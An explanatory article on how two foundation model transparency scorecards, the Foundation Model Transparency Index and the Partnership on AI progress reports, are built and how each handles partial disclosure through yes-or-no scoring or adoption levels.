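# How transparency scorecards for foundation model developers score partial disclosure

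## What transparency scorecards rate and how they are made

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training one takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, so a small number of developers build the prominent models, which thousands of companies and a large part of the public depend on. Much of what outsiders know about a model is what its developer chooses to publish. A transparency scorecard is a published rating of several developers against the same criteria, meant to measure how much each one discloses.

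Two scorecards have had more than one edition. University researchers have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) since 2023. It covers a model's whole life, from training data to use. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together companies, civil-society groups and academics, issued progress reports in 2025 and 2026. The reports cover only what happens after a model's release.

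### What a developer can disclose, and who wants to know

A developer can disclose which websites it crawled for training data, which collections it licensed and for how much, whether it trained on its own customers' conversations, and what it paid the workers who wrote or labelled examples. It can describe the computing power it used, including the number and type of chips, how long they ran, how much electricity and water they used, and the resulting carbon emissions. It can publish the results of its pre-release tests of the model's abilities and dangers, along with the code and prompts needed to repeat them. After release, it can report how many people use the model, in which countries and for what purposes, as well as incidents such as security breaches and misuse.

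*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were most secretive about training data, training compute, usage and the effects of use. Most publish plenty of test results, but no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that figure, it is hard to know whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

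Different outsiders want different information. Researchers want the overlap figure, businesses choosing a supplier want to know how the model fails, and legislators need numbers to decide whether a rule is worth its cost. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 PAI report by Pratt and Tanjaya, gives an example of the last. If developers published the share or number of prompts that produce sexual images of people without their consent, policymakers could make a rule proportionate to the problem.

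*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), the paper that launched the FMTI, also draws an argument from the history of social media, where companies revealed little about how they moderated content and shared user data, and the public learned of the harm afterwards. The paper describes the same pattern starting with AI. OpenAI, for instance, openly withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data from the model's technical report.

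Companies usually answer that such information is proprietary or that releasing it would be dangerous, and sometimes they have a point. Pratt and Tanjaya say that a full public report on a flaw that exposes user data could violate those users' privacy, and that some information should go only to trusted parties. So even people who make scorecards don't consider it ideal to publish everything.

### Making a scorecard

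The FMTI is the better documented of the two, and its 2025 edition took the team a year. The work goes roughly like this.

"Transparency" is too vague to measure directly, so scorecard makers first divide it into indicators, which are specific criteria they score separately. An FMTI indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. The notes and examples together make up the rubric, the written rules for which evidence earns which score. The 2025 edition has 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens downstream, among users and in the economy. Outside researchers and an advisory board reviewed the indicators before the team used them.

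Earlier editions had shown that companies disclosed nothing on some topics, so the team narrowed several indicators for 2025. For example, a developer now has to account for only its five largest data sources instead of all of them. This requirement is easier to meet and still useful. But the team also made other indicators stricter, so a point in 2025 may represent less or more disclosure than a point on the same topic in 2023.

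Next, the makers choose which developers to score. In 2025 the FMTI team contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed to take part. Each chose one flagship model in consultation with the team. The team then added six companies that had sent nothing, because a scorecard without Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek would have had obvious gaps. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and do not appear. One company said it declined because it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

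The seven participating companies had four weeks, with up to two more on request, to write reports addressing all 100 indicators. For the other six, the team searched company websites, code repositories, research papers, regulatory filings and model cards (short documents in which developers describe a model). An AI agent ran the same search in parallel. It found relevant material that the human searchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed material they had found for an average of eight. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, so people had to check everything.

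A blank in any scorecard can mean that the developer did not publish the information or that the scorers did not find it.

Using the collected evidence, two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, a total of 1,300 company-indicator pairs, and discussed their disagreements. The team then sent each company its provisional scores and the reasons for them. Companies had a week to send a first reply, and many then had long email exchanges and video calls with the team. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

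The average before the companies replied was therefore about 31 out of 100, so nearly a quarter of the final average came from this stage, although a small part of the change came from the team making its own scoring consistent across companies. As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, the final score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into the exchange. This can be seen as a distortion, or as the scorecard working, since a company may publish new information to win a point.

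Finally, the FMTI team adds up each company's points into a total out of 100, with subtotals for the three groups of indicators, and publishes the totals alongside the scored reports.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton created the index, according to the project's own page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The 2025 paper's lead author is at Berkeley. The advisory board includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

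The first edition, in October 2023, scored 10 developers, who averaged 37 out of 100. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) applied the same 100 indicators to 14 developers about six months later, and the average rose to 58. In the December 2025 edition, 13 developers averaged 40.69, but the team had rewritten most of the indicators, so this average is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14, for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95, for IBM.

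No 2026 edition seems to have appeared as of early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is a separate yearly survey of the whole field, and the decline in transparency it reports is the one from 2025.

### The Partnership on AI's progress reports

Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya wrote both PAI reports. Instead of 100 indicators they use four broad practices, each with a handful of "processes" under it, and a process is the nearest thing PAI has to an indicator. The 2025 report had 18:

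- **Share usage information** (five processes). Examples are surveying users, letting trusted outsiders analyse activity logs, and reporting usage statistics by country, sector or use case.
- **Enable and share research on societal impact** (five). Developers report on labour, the environment and AI-generated media, say what access outside researchers get, and disclose what money and staff they commit to such research.
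- **Report incidents and disclose policy violations** (four). Two of these concern monitoring. The others are publishing summaries of what the monitoring found and reporting incidents to a third party.
- **Share user feedback** (four). A developer explains how people can send feedback, summarises what they sent, says what follows from a complaint, and gives people some incentive to take part.

Pratt and Tanjaya used steps similar to the FMTI's. They drew up the list of processes through a workshop and a working group of 18 organisations, picked 12 developers as a sample of the field, reviewed what those developers had made public, and asked each one to check the facts. Four of the 12 (Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI) did not respond.

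The FMTI gives each company a score, while the 2025 PAI report rates all 12 developers as a group. The report gives each process one level of adoption, from none to high, and adds written notes and examples.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (April 2026) draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It rates the progress of "practice leaders" and the rest of the field separately. The four practices stayed the same. In *Report on foundation model impacts released*, Smith (2026) reports 19 processes and lists the 13 developers: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI.

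Nine of those 13 also have a 2025 FMTI score. Of the other four, Cohere and Microsoft declined to take part in the FMTI, Stability AI never answered, and the Allen Institute was ineligible because the FMTI's rules exclude non-profits. AI21 Labs, Midjourney, Writer and xAI have FMTI scores but are not in the PAI report, which therefore leaves out two of the FMTI's top three developers and two of its bottom three.

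### Disclosure is not good conduct

A developer can score high by disclosing its practices, even if those practices are bad. Bommasani and colleagues give an example from the first FMTI, which had an indicator for the wages of data workers. A developer that disclosed paying one cent an hour would earn the point, while one that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not.

A developer that discloses paying workers a cent an hour scores higher on wage disclosure than one that pays $20 and keeps it secret, because the scorecard is meant to help outsiders judge conduct. Journalists, unions and customers can hold the published wage against the first developer. They cannot check the second developer's $20 wage, praise it, or notice if it drops to $10. Bommasani and colleagues see disclosure as a first step that lets other people judge conduct, and they warn that companies may use transparency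 to look responsible without changing anything.

PAI's ratings have the same limit. Two developers that both say they monitor for violations of their rules both count as having adopted the process, even if one catches most violations and the other hardly any. Pratt and Tanjaya state that they do not assess quality in the rating.

However, some scorecard items reflect what a developer does as well as what it discloses. One 2025 FMTI indicator is whether the developer runs a public bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws, and a developer cannot truthfully disclose a scheme it doesn't have. PAI's two monitoring processes are also things a developer does rather than publishes. A high score therefore gives some information about conduct, but not much.

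### Where a half-disclosure goes

The simplest way to score the evidence is yes-or-no, which the FMTI uses. Each indicator earns either 1 or 0. For example, a developer gets 1 on the compute provider indicator if it names the company whose machines trained the model, and 0 if it doesn't. Nine of the 13 companies got the point in 2025. Yes-or-no scoring suits this indicator well because a company's name is hard to disclose partially.

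The alternative is an ordinal scale, a set of ordered levels with no defined distances between them. For example, a scale for disclosure of training energy could use "none" when the developer says nothing, "low" when it says only that it tracks its energy use, "medium" when it gives a total, and "high" when it also gives the method behind the total. High is better than medium, and medium is better than low, but the two steps aren't necessarily the same size, and medium isn't necessarily worth twice as much as low.

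Most of what developers publish is harder to score yes or no than the name of a compute provider. Suppose a developer announces how many people use its model each week but gives no breakdown by country or purpose. If the indicator covers both the total and the breakdown, this is a partial disclosure, meaning public information that provides only part of what the indicator covers. Under yes-or-no scoring, the rater must give the developer the same score as one that published everything or one that published nothing, depending on the threshold, the least disclosure that earns the point.

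An ordinal scale seems fairer because it allows a middle score, but someone must still write a threshold for every level, and each new threshold creates borderline cases. Very different disclosures can also receive the same middle score. Suppose a second developer publishes percentages by purpose and country but no total. It has disclosed the half that the first developer withheld, and a rater could reasonably give both of them "medium".

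## Yes-or-no scoring and the half-disclosures it hides

The FMTI has no middle score for partial disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues scored every indicator 0 or 1 in 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same indicators and thresholds, and in 2025 the team again scored each indicator 0 or 1. Some summaries wrongly say that the index awards 0.5 for partial disclosure, possibly because the 2023 paper mentions half-points, but the scorers turned those into whole scores.

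### From definition to score

The 2023 indicator for compute hardware shows how the rule works. Its definition is a single question about whether the developer discloses the amount and type of the main hardware it used to build the model. Under the indicator's notes, the developer must give the number of chips to at least one significant figure, as in "800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs", but needn't explain how it connected them. A developer gets 0 if it names the chip without the number, or if it describes the hardware it generally uses without saying what it used for this model.

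The scorers then look for evidence. They count only public information that the developer itself states explicitly or links to. They don't infer missing information, even when the inference is easy. For example, a company that trains on its own machines gets 0 for hardware ownership until it says it owns them, even if it thought this too obvious to mention. The 2024 paper's reason for this strictness is that anyone should be able to rescore a developer from the same documents and get the same result.

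Finally, each scorer records the score, the source, and a written justification that weighs the source against the notes. The 2023 edition scored 10 developers on 100 indicators, and the team published all 1,000 records. For half-disclosures, the justification is the important part of the record, because a yes-or-no score cannot show that a disclosure was partial.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a scored company report from the 2025 edition, shows the current format. One indicator covers web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training data. To earn the point, a developer must disclose its crawler's name and how website owners can opt out, including whether and how the crawler respects robots.txt, the file where they list what crawlers may collect. The report gives a sample answer after the rule.

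The next indicator in the same report covers the five largest sources of training data that came from the developer's own users. Anthropic's score is 0, but beneath it the scorers cite a relevant passage in the system card for Claude 4, a long document that Anthropic published about the model. Someone who read only the score could easily conclude that Anthropic had published nothing on the subject, rather than too little.

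### Why the team chose yes or no

Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons for scoring this way. It made scoring simpler, because researchers could focus on one sharp distinction per indicator. It made the first round of scoring less subjective, because each decision had a narrow criterion. And it reduced overlap between indicators, because each had to be simple enough for a yes-or-no answer.

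The first reason is sound. A scorer with two possible scores has one threshold to apply, and a scorer with four levels has three.

The second is only partly convincing, because applying the notes now takes much of the judgement. For the use of human labour, a developer earns the point with a "reasonable best-effort description". For environmental effects other than carbon emissions, it needs a discussion that is "meaningful, though potentially incomplete". Two careful people can disagree about what is meaningful. The FMTI's scorers agree on most indicators, but when they disagree, the whole point is at stake. On a four-level scale, two scorers who disagreed about a borderline case would usually be only one level apart.

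The third reason is an argument for narrow indicators, which scorecard makers could also rate on four levels. But the yes-or-no rule pushes them towards narrow indicators, since broad questions rarely have yes-or-no answers.

The 2023 paper acknowledges that yes-or-no scoring may leave out valuable information that a more complex scheme would capture. Some members of the team had used a five-level rubric in earlier work.

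### Two errors the team concedes

The 2023 paper's limitations section describes two errors. The first is that developers who disclose very different amounts can all score 1 on an indicator, because publishing more than the threshold requires doesn't raise the score.

The 2023 indicator on acceptable uses, for example, covers permitted uses, prohibited uses, and restricted uses (those that need the developer's permission or a separate contract). Under the indicator's notes, a developer gets the point for disclosing any two of the three. A developer that never explains which uses need permission can therefore get the same 1 as one that describes all three categories in detail.

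The second error is that developers who disclose too little get the same 0 as developers who disclose nothing. In 2023, all ten developers got 0 for compute usage, the total number of calculations used to build the model, because none had stated the number precisely enough. Some had published nothing about compute, but several had published enough for an outsider to estimate the number or its upper limit, and for many purposes an estimate would be enough.

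The 2024 edition has more examples, because companies submitted their own reports and the team published even the parts that earned no points. One indicator covers data creators, the people who made the text and images in the training data. AI21 Labs wrote that most of the world's internet users come from industrialised countries and are wealthier, younger and more often male. That reveals very little about AI21's own data, so a 0 seems fair.

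Other companies said their data workers earn more than the local minimum wage. A reader who knows which country the workers are in can work out a minimum figure from that, so the statement is much more useful than no disclosure. It still did not satisfy the wage indicator.

In 2024, developers published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. This suggests that about one new disclosure in seven earned no point. This rough estimate could be too high, because some of those disclosures may have concerned indicators on which the developer already had the point, or too low, because it leaves out half-disclosures that were public before the 2024 edition began. Still, it suggests that insufficient disclosures are common enough to matter.

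A 0 can also mean that the developer thought the question did not apply to it. Several companies asked the 2024 team to mark certain indicators "Not Applicable" because of their business model, such as selling to other businesses and sharing information with customers privately, but yes-or-no scoring had no such option.

### Rounding up, and points for saying no

The 2023 scorers were lenient in borderline cases. When a disclosure seemed to deserve "some version of a half-point", they usually rounded it up to 1. They also read companies' documents with deference and often awarded the point in unclear cases. Bommasani and colleagues accept that some scores are probably higher than the evidence justifies.

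Rounding in either direction misrepresents a borderline developer. Rounding up makes it look fully open, and rounding down, which the 2024 paper raised as a possibility for future editions, would make it look silent. Neither direction is obviously right. Rounding up is more generous to companies that are trying, but people who use the scores could rely more on a 1 if partial disclosures were rounded down.

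The 2023 rules also let a developer earn a point with either of two kinds of negative answer. Outsiders learn much more from one than from the other.

In one version, the developer says that it doesn't do the thing in question. A company that says users have no way to send it feedback has answered fully, even if the answer is disappointing. OpenAI gained its only extra point of the 2024 edition this way. It explained that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it could not detect text from GPT-4. The point seems deserved, because outsiders learned something useful.

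Such answers can change an average considerably, though. The average score for data labour rose from 17% in 2023 to 50% in 2024, largely because three developers, including Microsoft and Mistral, used no outside data workers. The other 11 developers averaged 36%. Of the developers that disclosed using outside workers, only Stability AI published what it paid them.

In the other version, the developer says that it won't share the information. According to the 2023 paper's limitations section, this also earned the point, even though an outsider learns only that the developer knows about the question and has declined to answer it. The paper lists this kind of refusal as a way to game the index.

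In practice, a stated refusal didn't always earn credit. In 2024 the German developer Aleph Alpha explained that it couldn't give outsiders access to its training data because copyright law required it to delete the data after use. The index has two indicators for data access, and the 14 developers together earned two of the 28 available points (7%). The StarCoder project, run by BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, earned every point for the resources behind its model, so both of those points went to StarCoder. Aleph Alpha's explanation therefore earned nothing.

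### Splitting an indicator into pieces

The FMTI addresses the two errors by splitting a complex indicator into several narrow ones, each covering one aspect of the topic. A partial disclosure then earns some of the points, and the 1s and 0s show which parts are missing.

In the 2023 scores, Meta and Stability AI each earned four of the seven compute points. The table below shows their scores on three of the seven indicators, then the single rating each would get on a hypothetical four-level scale where each level stands for one more disclosed item.

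| | Meta (Llama 2) | Stability AI (Stable Diffusion 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute hardware | 0 | 1 |
| Energy usage | 1 | 0 |
| Carbon emissions | 1 | 1 |
| One four-level rating of all three | medium | medium |

The three separate scores show that Meta's disclosure fell short on hardware and Stability AI's on energy. A researcher comparing models' electricity use would know to look in Meta's documents. With only the four-level rating, which gives both companies "medium", the researcher would have to search both sets of documents.

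Three yes-or-no indicators preserve more detail than a single four-level rating because they can produce eight different patterns (2 × 2 × 2) rather than four results. "None" and "high" lose no detail, since there is only one way to disclose no items and one way to disclose all three. But "low" and "medium" each cover three different patterns of partial disclosure, which the rating doesn't distinguish.

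Splitting an indicator into several can also show how far companies are willing to go on a topic. In 2024, 12 of the 14 developers described their model's risks, and eight demonstrated them with examples that the public could follow. Only five had published rigorous tests of unintentional harms such as bias, and four had done so for deliberate misuse such as fraud. A single yes-or-no indicator for "risks" would have given a point to most developers or only a few, depending on the threshold. The separate indicators run roughly from easy to hard, so counting the points gives something close to an ordinal scale.

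But splitting a topic into separate indicators cannot show how detailed each disclosure is. A developer that publishes only a single number for energy use scores 1, and so does one that also publishes its method, assumptions and range of uncertainty. An ordinal scale could score these differently. The FMTI could record the difference only by adding another indicator, such as one for the method.

Splitting indicators also has no natural stopping point. Even the narrow hardware indicator covers two facts, the type of chip and the number, and a developer that publishes only one of them gets 0. The team could split that indicator again, but every new indicator needs its own definition, notes, evidence and two scorers. For 13 companies, each one adds 26 scoring decisions, plus discussion of any disagreements.

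Another, more practical reason the 2024 paper gives for splitting indicators is that companies had misread some of them. A company that misreads an indicator may disclose the wrong part of the information, and a narrower indicator makes this less likely.

### How the 2025 edition moved the thresholds

Wan and colleagues count 55 completely new indicators in the 2025 edition and nine that stayed the same. They made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones.

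The team gives the capabilities indicator as an example of a threshold that had been too low. Until 2024, a developer earned the point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. The team decided that it was useless to describe a language model as capable of "text generation", since every language model is. A generic description no longer earns the point, because the new indicator requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised for during post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's behaviour.

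The team also tightened its rule on whether outsiders can repeat a developer's tests. Under its old notes, the team treated tests on standard benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions, as reproducible enough, and sometimes accepted an explanation of why a test couldn't be repeated. Now the developer has to publish the code and the prompts. The team cites research in which seemingly minor details of how people ran a test had a large effect on the results, so knowing only the benchmark's name isn't enough to check a score. The new rule seems a clear improvement, and "code and prompts" is also much easier to score consistently than "sufficiently described".

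Developers now need to name no more than five sources for each type of data, a lower threshold than the one that only Hugging Face met in 2023. Public datasets, licensed data, users' data, new data from human workers and synthetic data (data that AI models generate) each have their own indicator. With separate indicators and a lower threshold, a company that is open about its public datasets but secretive about its licences can now earn a point for the public datasets. The scorers were also lenient about how companies ranked their sources. However, a developer that names five sources of licensed data scores 1 whether they supply nearly all of that data or only a small part of it.

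The most debatable change concerns information that a developer doesn't have. For example, a developer that rents computers from a cloud provider may need the provider's figures to report its energy use. In 2025, it can earn the point by saying that it lacks the figure and naming the provider. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the developer says so clearly.

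It makes sense not to penalise a developer for a figure it can't get, and outsiders at least learn whom to ask. But a 1 for energy use can now mean that a developer published either a number or the name of its cloud provider, and the name is no use to anyone adding up the industry's electricity use. A developer that can't get the figures could perhaps earn the points for energy, carbon and water with much the same sentence. Only the published reports show which kind of answer a company gave.

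The team also merged some indicators to fit 55 new ones into a fixed total of 100, and merging undoes the benefit of splitting. A model's input formats, output formats, size, components and architecture, which were five separate indicators in 2023, became one in 2025, and a developer has to disclose all five to satisfy its definition. On the index's results page, Bommasani and colleagues report that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, including this indicator. Yet a table in the 2025 paper lists the input and output formats of all 13 models, so at least two of the five facts appear to be public for each of those six companies. Those facts could have earned each company two points under the old indicators.

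A single 2025 indicator also combines three from 2023 on data workers' pay, location and labour protections. It covers a developer's five largest sources of human-made data. In 2023, Anthropic earned the point for pay and OpenAI earned the one for protections. Read literally, the 2025 indicator would give 0 to a company that disclosed only what either company did in 2023.

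## Rating adoption in levels instead of yes or no

The Partnership on AI's 2025 report rates the adoption of each process as none, low, medium or high. Each level stands for the number of developers, out of the 12 in the sample, that have adopted the process. Counting them requires a yes-or-no decision about each developer, like the FMTI's 1s and 0s, so the two middle levels don't give partial credit to a developer that publishes half of what a rater wants to see.

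### From 12 decisions to one level

Pratt and Tanjaya define the levels as follows, using the evidence they had in November 2024.

| Level | Developers that have adopted the process | What the authors conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 12 | Developers face obstacles that will take significant work to overcome |
| Low | 1 to 3, or at least one partial implementation | The field has early examples to build on, but needs more work |
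| Medium | 4 to 6 | The field can learn from good examples |
| High | 7 to 12 | Developers should identify best practices and agree on them |

The cut-offs between levels are 25% and 50% of the sample. A process that seven of the 12 developers have adopted therefore gets the same level as one that all 12 have adopted. One more developer can move a process from low to medium.

One of the 18 processes has no level. Regulators and universities don't need a developer's help to survey how people use AI models, so Pratt and Tanjaya marked that process "N/A" and described its progress in words.

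For the other 17, the boundaries between levels are exact, but the level assigned depends on the authors' judgment of whether what each developer did was "sufficient" to count as adopting a process. Their methodology appendix doesn't define "sufficient", either in general or for any particular process. The FMTI's notes are sometimes vague, but they at least specify what a developer must publish to earn each point.

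### Where partial implementations go

Partial implementations affect only whether a process is rated none or low. A process gets at least a low if one developer has partly adopted it, and additional partial adopters don't raise the rating. For example, a process that three developers have fully adopted and nine have partly adopted gets a low, as does a process that one developer has partly adopted and the other 11 haven't adopted at all.

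The label "low" covers about half of the possible outcomes. If each of the 12 developers has adopted a process fully, partly or not at all, the totals can come out in 91 different ways. Of these, 45 are "low", 24 are "medium", 21 are "high" and one is "none". These outcomes aren't equally likely.

Environmental reporting is a good example. The report's annex, which lists evidence for each process, draws on what companies told the FMTI in 2024. BigCode, IBM and Meta disclosed compute, energy and carbon emissions, Stability AI disclosed energy and carbon, and Microsoft disclosed only compute. Pratt and Tanjaya rated adoption as low, which is the level if the first three companies count as adopters and the other two as partial. If two of the three items had been enough, Stability AI would have been a fourth adopter and the level would have been medium.

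A stricter rater could have reached a different count, because the process also covers water use and the location of data centres. Of these five developers, the annex credits only BigCode and IBM with disclosing anything on such matters. Two adopters would still have meant a low rating. The level would be the same whether Meta's disclosure counted as full or partial, so readers can't tell from it how the authors treated that disclosure.

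Pratt and Tanjaya also had to decide when a measure was too limited to count as partial adoption. Google's SynthID tool embeds digital watermarks in AI-generated images, audio, text and video. This resembles one PAI process, which is to implement and track watermarks or other identifiers. But Pratt and Tanjaya note that the tool doesn't count as adoption by a developer, and they rated the process "none". Perhaps they had seen no evidence that Google tracks the marked material. If they had considered SynthID a partial implementation, their rule would have required a rating of "low".

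### Incident summaries, from evidence to rating

Another process is sharing summaries of internal reports on incidents and policy violations. For example, a developer might publish how many accounts it closed for fraud and what the users had tried to do. Pratt and Tanjaya rated adoption of this process as low.

The annex lists evidence from two developers. In 2023, Anthropic wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that it was preparing to share information about certain threats with other AI labs. In October 2024 it promised to periodically publish information about internal reports of possible breaches of the policy, along with summaries of its reports on safeguards. By November 2024 it had published none of this. The evidence from OpenAI is a status page that lists outages and performance problems.

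The other entries are three public databases run by outsiders. PAI was a founding partner of one of them, the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another, which uses machine learning to find and classify incidents in the news. These databases are useful, but they do not contain developers' summaries of their own records. According to another part of the annex, Microsoft detects violations but does not publish summaries of them.

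On this list alone, "none" would be at least as easy to defend as "low", because a promise to publish summaries isn't a summary and a log of outages has little to do with misuse. However, the annex is incomplete, and the report also cites Google's transparency reports as an example of the wider practice, so the rating may rest on those. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether three developers had published full summaries or one had published part of a summary.

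Yes-or-no scores for each developer would have been clearer in this case. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably both have scored 0, and a note beside each score could have explained that one had made a promise and the other had published something off topic.

The evidence has since improved. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, describe the threat intelligence report that Anthropic published that September, the latest in a series. Its cases include a domestic surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali, and work on guidance software for weapons in Yemen. Anthropic publishes these reports partly to help governments and other developers stop similar threats. (Wallace works at PAI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant with PAI among his clients.)

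That is a big change from an unfulfilled promise, but it might not affect the rating under the 2025 rule. Anthropic would count as one adopter, and the process would still be rated low until it had four adopters. The new reports are also incomplete, since case studies alone don't show how common a kind of misuse is.

### Ratings that are hard to retrace

For some processes, the level depends heavily on how generously the authors read the evidence. The report gives only two high ratings, one of them for disclosing the staff and money that a developer commits to studying its models' effects on society. Most of the evidence in the annex for this rating is that companies signed the voluntary AI commitments that the White House secured in 2023. Eight of the signatories the annex names were in PAI's sample, which is enough for a high rating.

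But a company can sign a general pledge without specifying how many people or how much money it will commit, so a stricter rater could have called most of these signatures partial implementations. The process's rating would then have dropped straight from high to low, unless at least four developers had published something more specific.

The level for summaries of user feedback is harder to explain. The annex lists seven developers: BigCode, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Nearly all the evidence consists of forums, discussion pages and chat channels where users post comments. These contain feedback but don't summarise it, and the authors themselves write that developers don't typically publish summaries. The level would be high if all seven forums counted in full and low if they all counted as partial. The published level is medium, so the authors either accepted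 only some of the forums or relied on evidence outside the annex.

For monitoring, the annex has clear statements from Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and IBM offer tools that let other companies check a model's inputs and outputs. Stability AI had committed to removing material that violates child safety, but the authors found no statement that it monitors for such material. Counting only the first five developers as adopters fits the published level of medium, while counting all eight would have made it high. Medium seems right, because offering monitoring tools to other companies is different from monitoring.

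The report lists monitoring for incidents and monitoring for policy violations as separate processes and rates both medium. But it assesses them together, because what companies call "abuse monitoring" could cover either, so the two ratings represent a single finding.

Pratt and Tanjaya link to a spreadsheet that analyzes the examples more fully than their report does, though most people who cite a level probably won't check it.

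### Why the authors use levels

Pratt and Tanjaya list the weakness of yes-or-no scoring among the limitations of their own method. They write that because they decide whether each implementation is sufficient, the rating may not fully account for a partial one, such as a usage total without a breakdown. They offer the four levels to reduce this problem, since levels keep the focus on the progress of the whole field. They also add written notes on each process.

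This reason has little to do with giving partial credit. The levels do keep a company from getting a 0 for partial disclosure, which would be unfair. But the authors' count of adopters still omits partial disclosure, so the written notes have to report it.

A count would also be more informative than a level, because readers can convert "five of the 12 developers have adopted this process" to "medium" but can't work out the number from "medium" alone.

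Level labels still have some advantages over exact counts. The 12 developers are a sample meant to represent the field, and in a sample this small, the difference between four adopters and five may not mean much. Each level also comes with advice for policymakers. "None" means that something is blocking adoption, while "high" suggests that it is time to agree on a standard. This is a reasonable way to brief someone who has 18 processes to consider and isn't interested in which companies adopted each one.

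The method may also suit an organisation that works with the companies it rates. The working group behind the report included people from five of the 12 developers: the Allen Institute for AI, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Contributors made more than 100 comments and suggestions on the draft, and PAI accepted the vast majority, although it kept control of the text. This probably made the report more accurate and the list of processes more realistic, but it also meant that some of the rated companies helped shape the list. The FMTI team, by contrast, consults companies mainly about their scores.

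Pratt and Tanjaya also concede that mixing open and restricted models is a limitation. Seven of the 12 developers were in the sample for an open model, which people can download and run on their own computers, where the developer can't easily watch for misuse. If only the five developers of restricted models could adopt a process, its level could never rise above medium, even if all five adopted it. But some developers of open models, such as Microsoft and Mistral, also run hosted services that they can monitor, so the limit isn't that strict. Pratt and Tanjaya flag the processes that are especially hard for open models, and they warn that a lower level may mean either that a process wasn't feasible or that developers weren't willing to adopt it.

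A similar problem affects the process on synthetic content (AI-generated media). According to a footnote to its low rating, some models may not be able to produce such content. The "N/A" mark applies to a whole process, not to a single developer, so a company to which the question doesn't apply is counted the same way as one that discloses nothing about it. Companies made much the same complaint to the FMTI team in 2024.

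### What the 2025 levels show

The table below counts the processes at each level under the four practices.

| Practice | N/A | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Enable and share research on societal impact | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Report incidents and disclose policy violations | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Share user feedback | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

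Eleven of the 17 processes were rated "low" or "none". Usage information scored worst. No developer in the sample had adopted tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders, and the available evidence of usage came largely from surveys, journalists and academic datasets. Under societal impact, the three processes for reporting on labour, the environment and synthetic content were all rated "low". Disclosure of the access given to outside researchers was rated "medium".

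Developers collected more information than they published. The report rated adoption medium for monitoring, low for summaries of what the monitoring found, and none for systematic reporting of incidents to a third party. Most developers gave users a way to send comments, often just a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and this practice received the report's other high rating. Few explained what happened to the comments afterwards. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason for it, such as collecting feedback to train their models.

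The gap between collecting and publishing is the most useful finding in the ratings, and it doesn't depend much on the doubtful cases. If the forums had been rated partial and the feedback summaries low, the gap would only look wider. The high rating for resourcing commitments matters more, because without it the societal impact practice would have nothing above medium and would look much weaker.

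### Leaders and the rest of the field in 2026

The 2026 report uses new labels. On the report's web page, Partnership on AI describes the progress of "practice leaders" and of the rest of the field on each practice as significant, moderate or limited.

| Practice | Practice leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Significant | Limited in one table, Moderate in another |
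| Enable and share research on societal impact | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and disclose policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The page doesn't define the three labels or explain what makes a company a practice leader. It also doesn't name the leaders, who may differ from one practice to another. Smith's summary of the report has no definitions either.

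The page presents the results in two tables, which disagree about the rest of the field's progress on usage information. One labels it "limited" and the other "moderate". The accompanying text doesn't settle which is correct, because its statement that the rest of the field often lags fits both. With either label, the rest of the field trails the leaders on usage and incidents and matches them on the other two practices. The gap on usage is two steps with "limited" and one step with "moderate". Anyone who cites this result should give both labels.

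The 2025 rating "medium" and the 2026 rating "moderate" seem to measure different things. A 2025 level describes how many developers had adopted a process by a certain date. The headings of the 2026 tables refer to progress made in 2025–2026, which suggests that the ratings measure change, but the introduction to the tables describes how well the leaders are adopting the practices, which suggests current adoption. A group that went from publishing nothing to publishing a little could have made significant progress and still have a low level of adoption.

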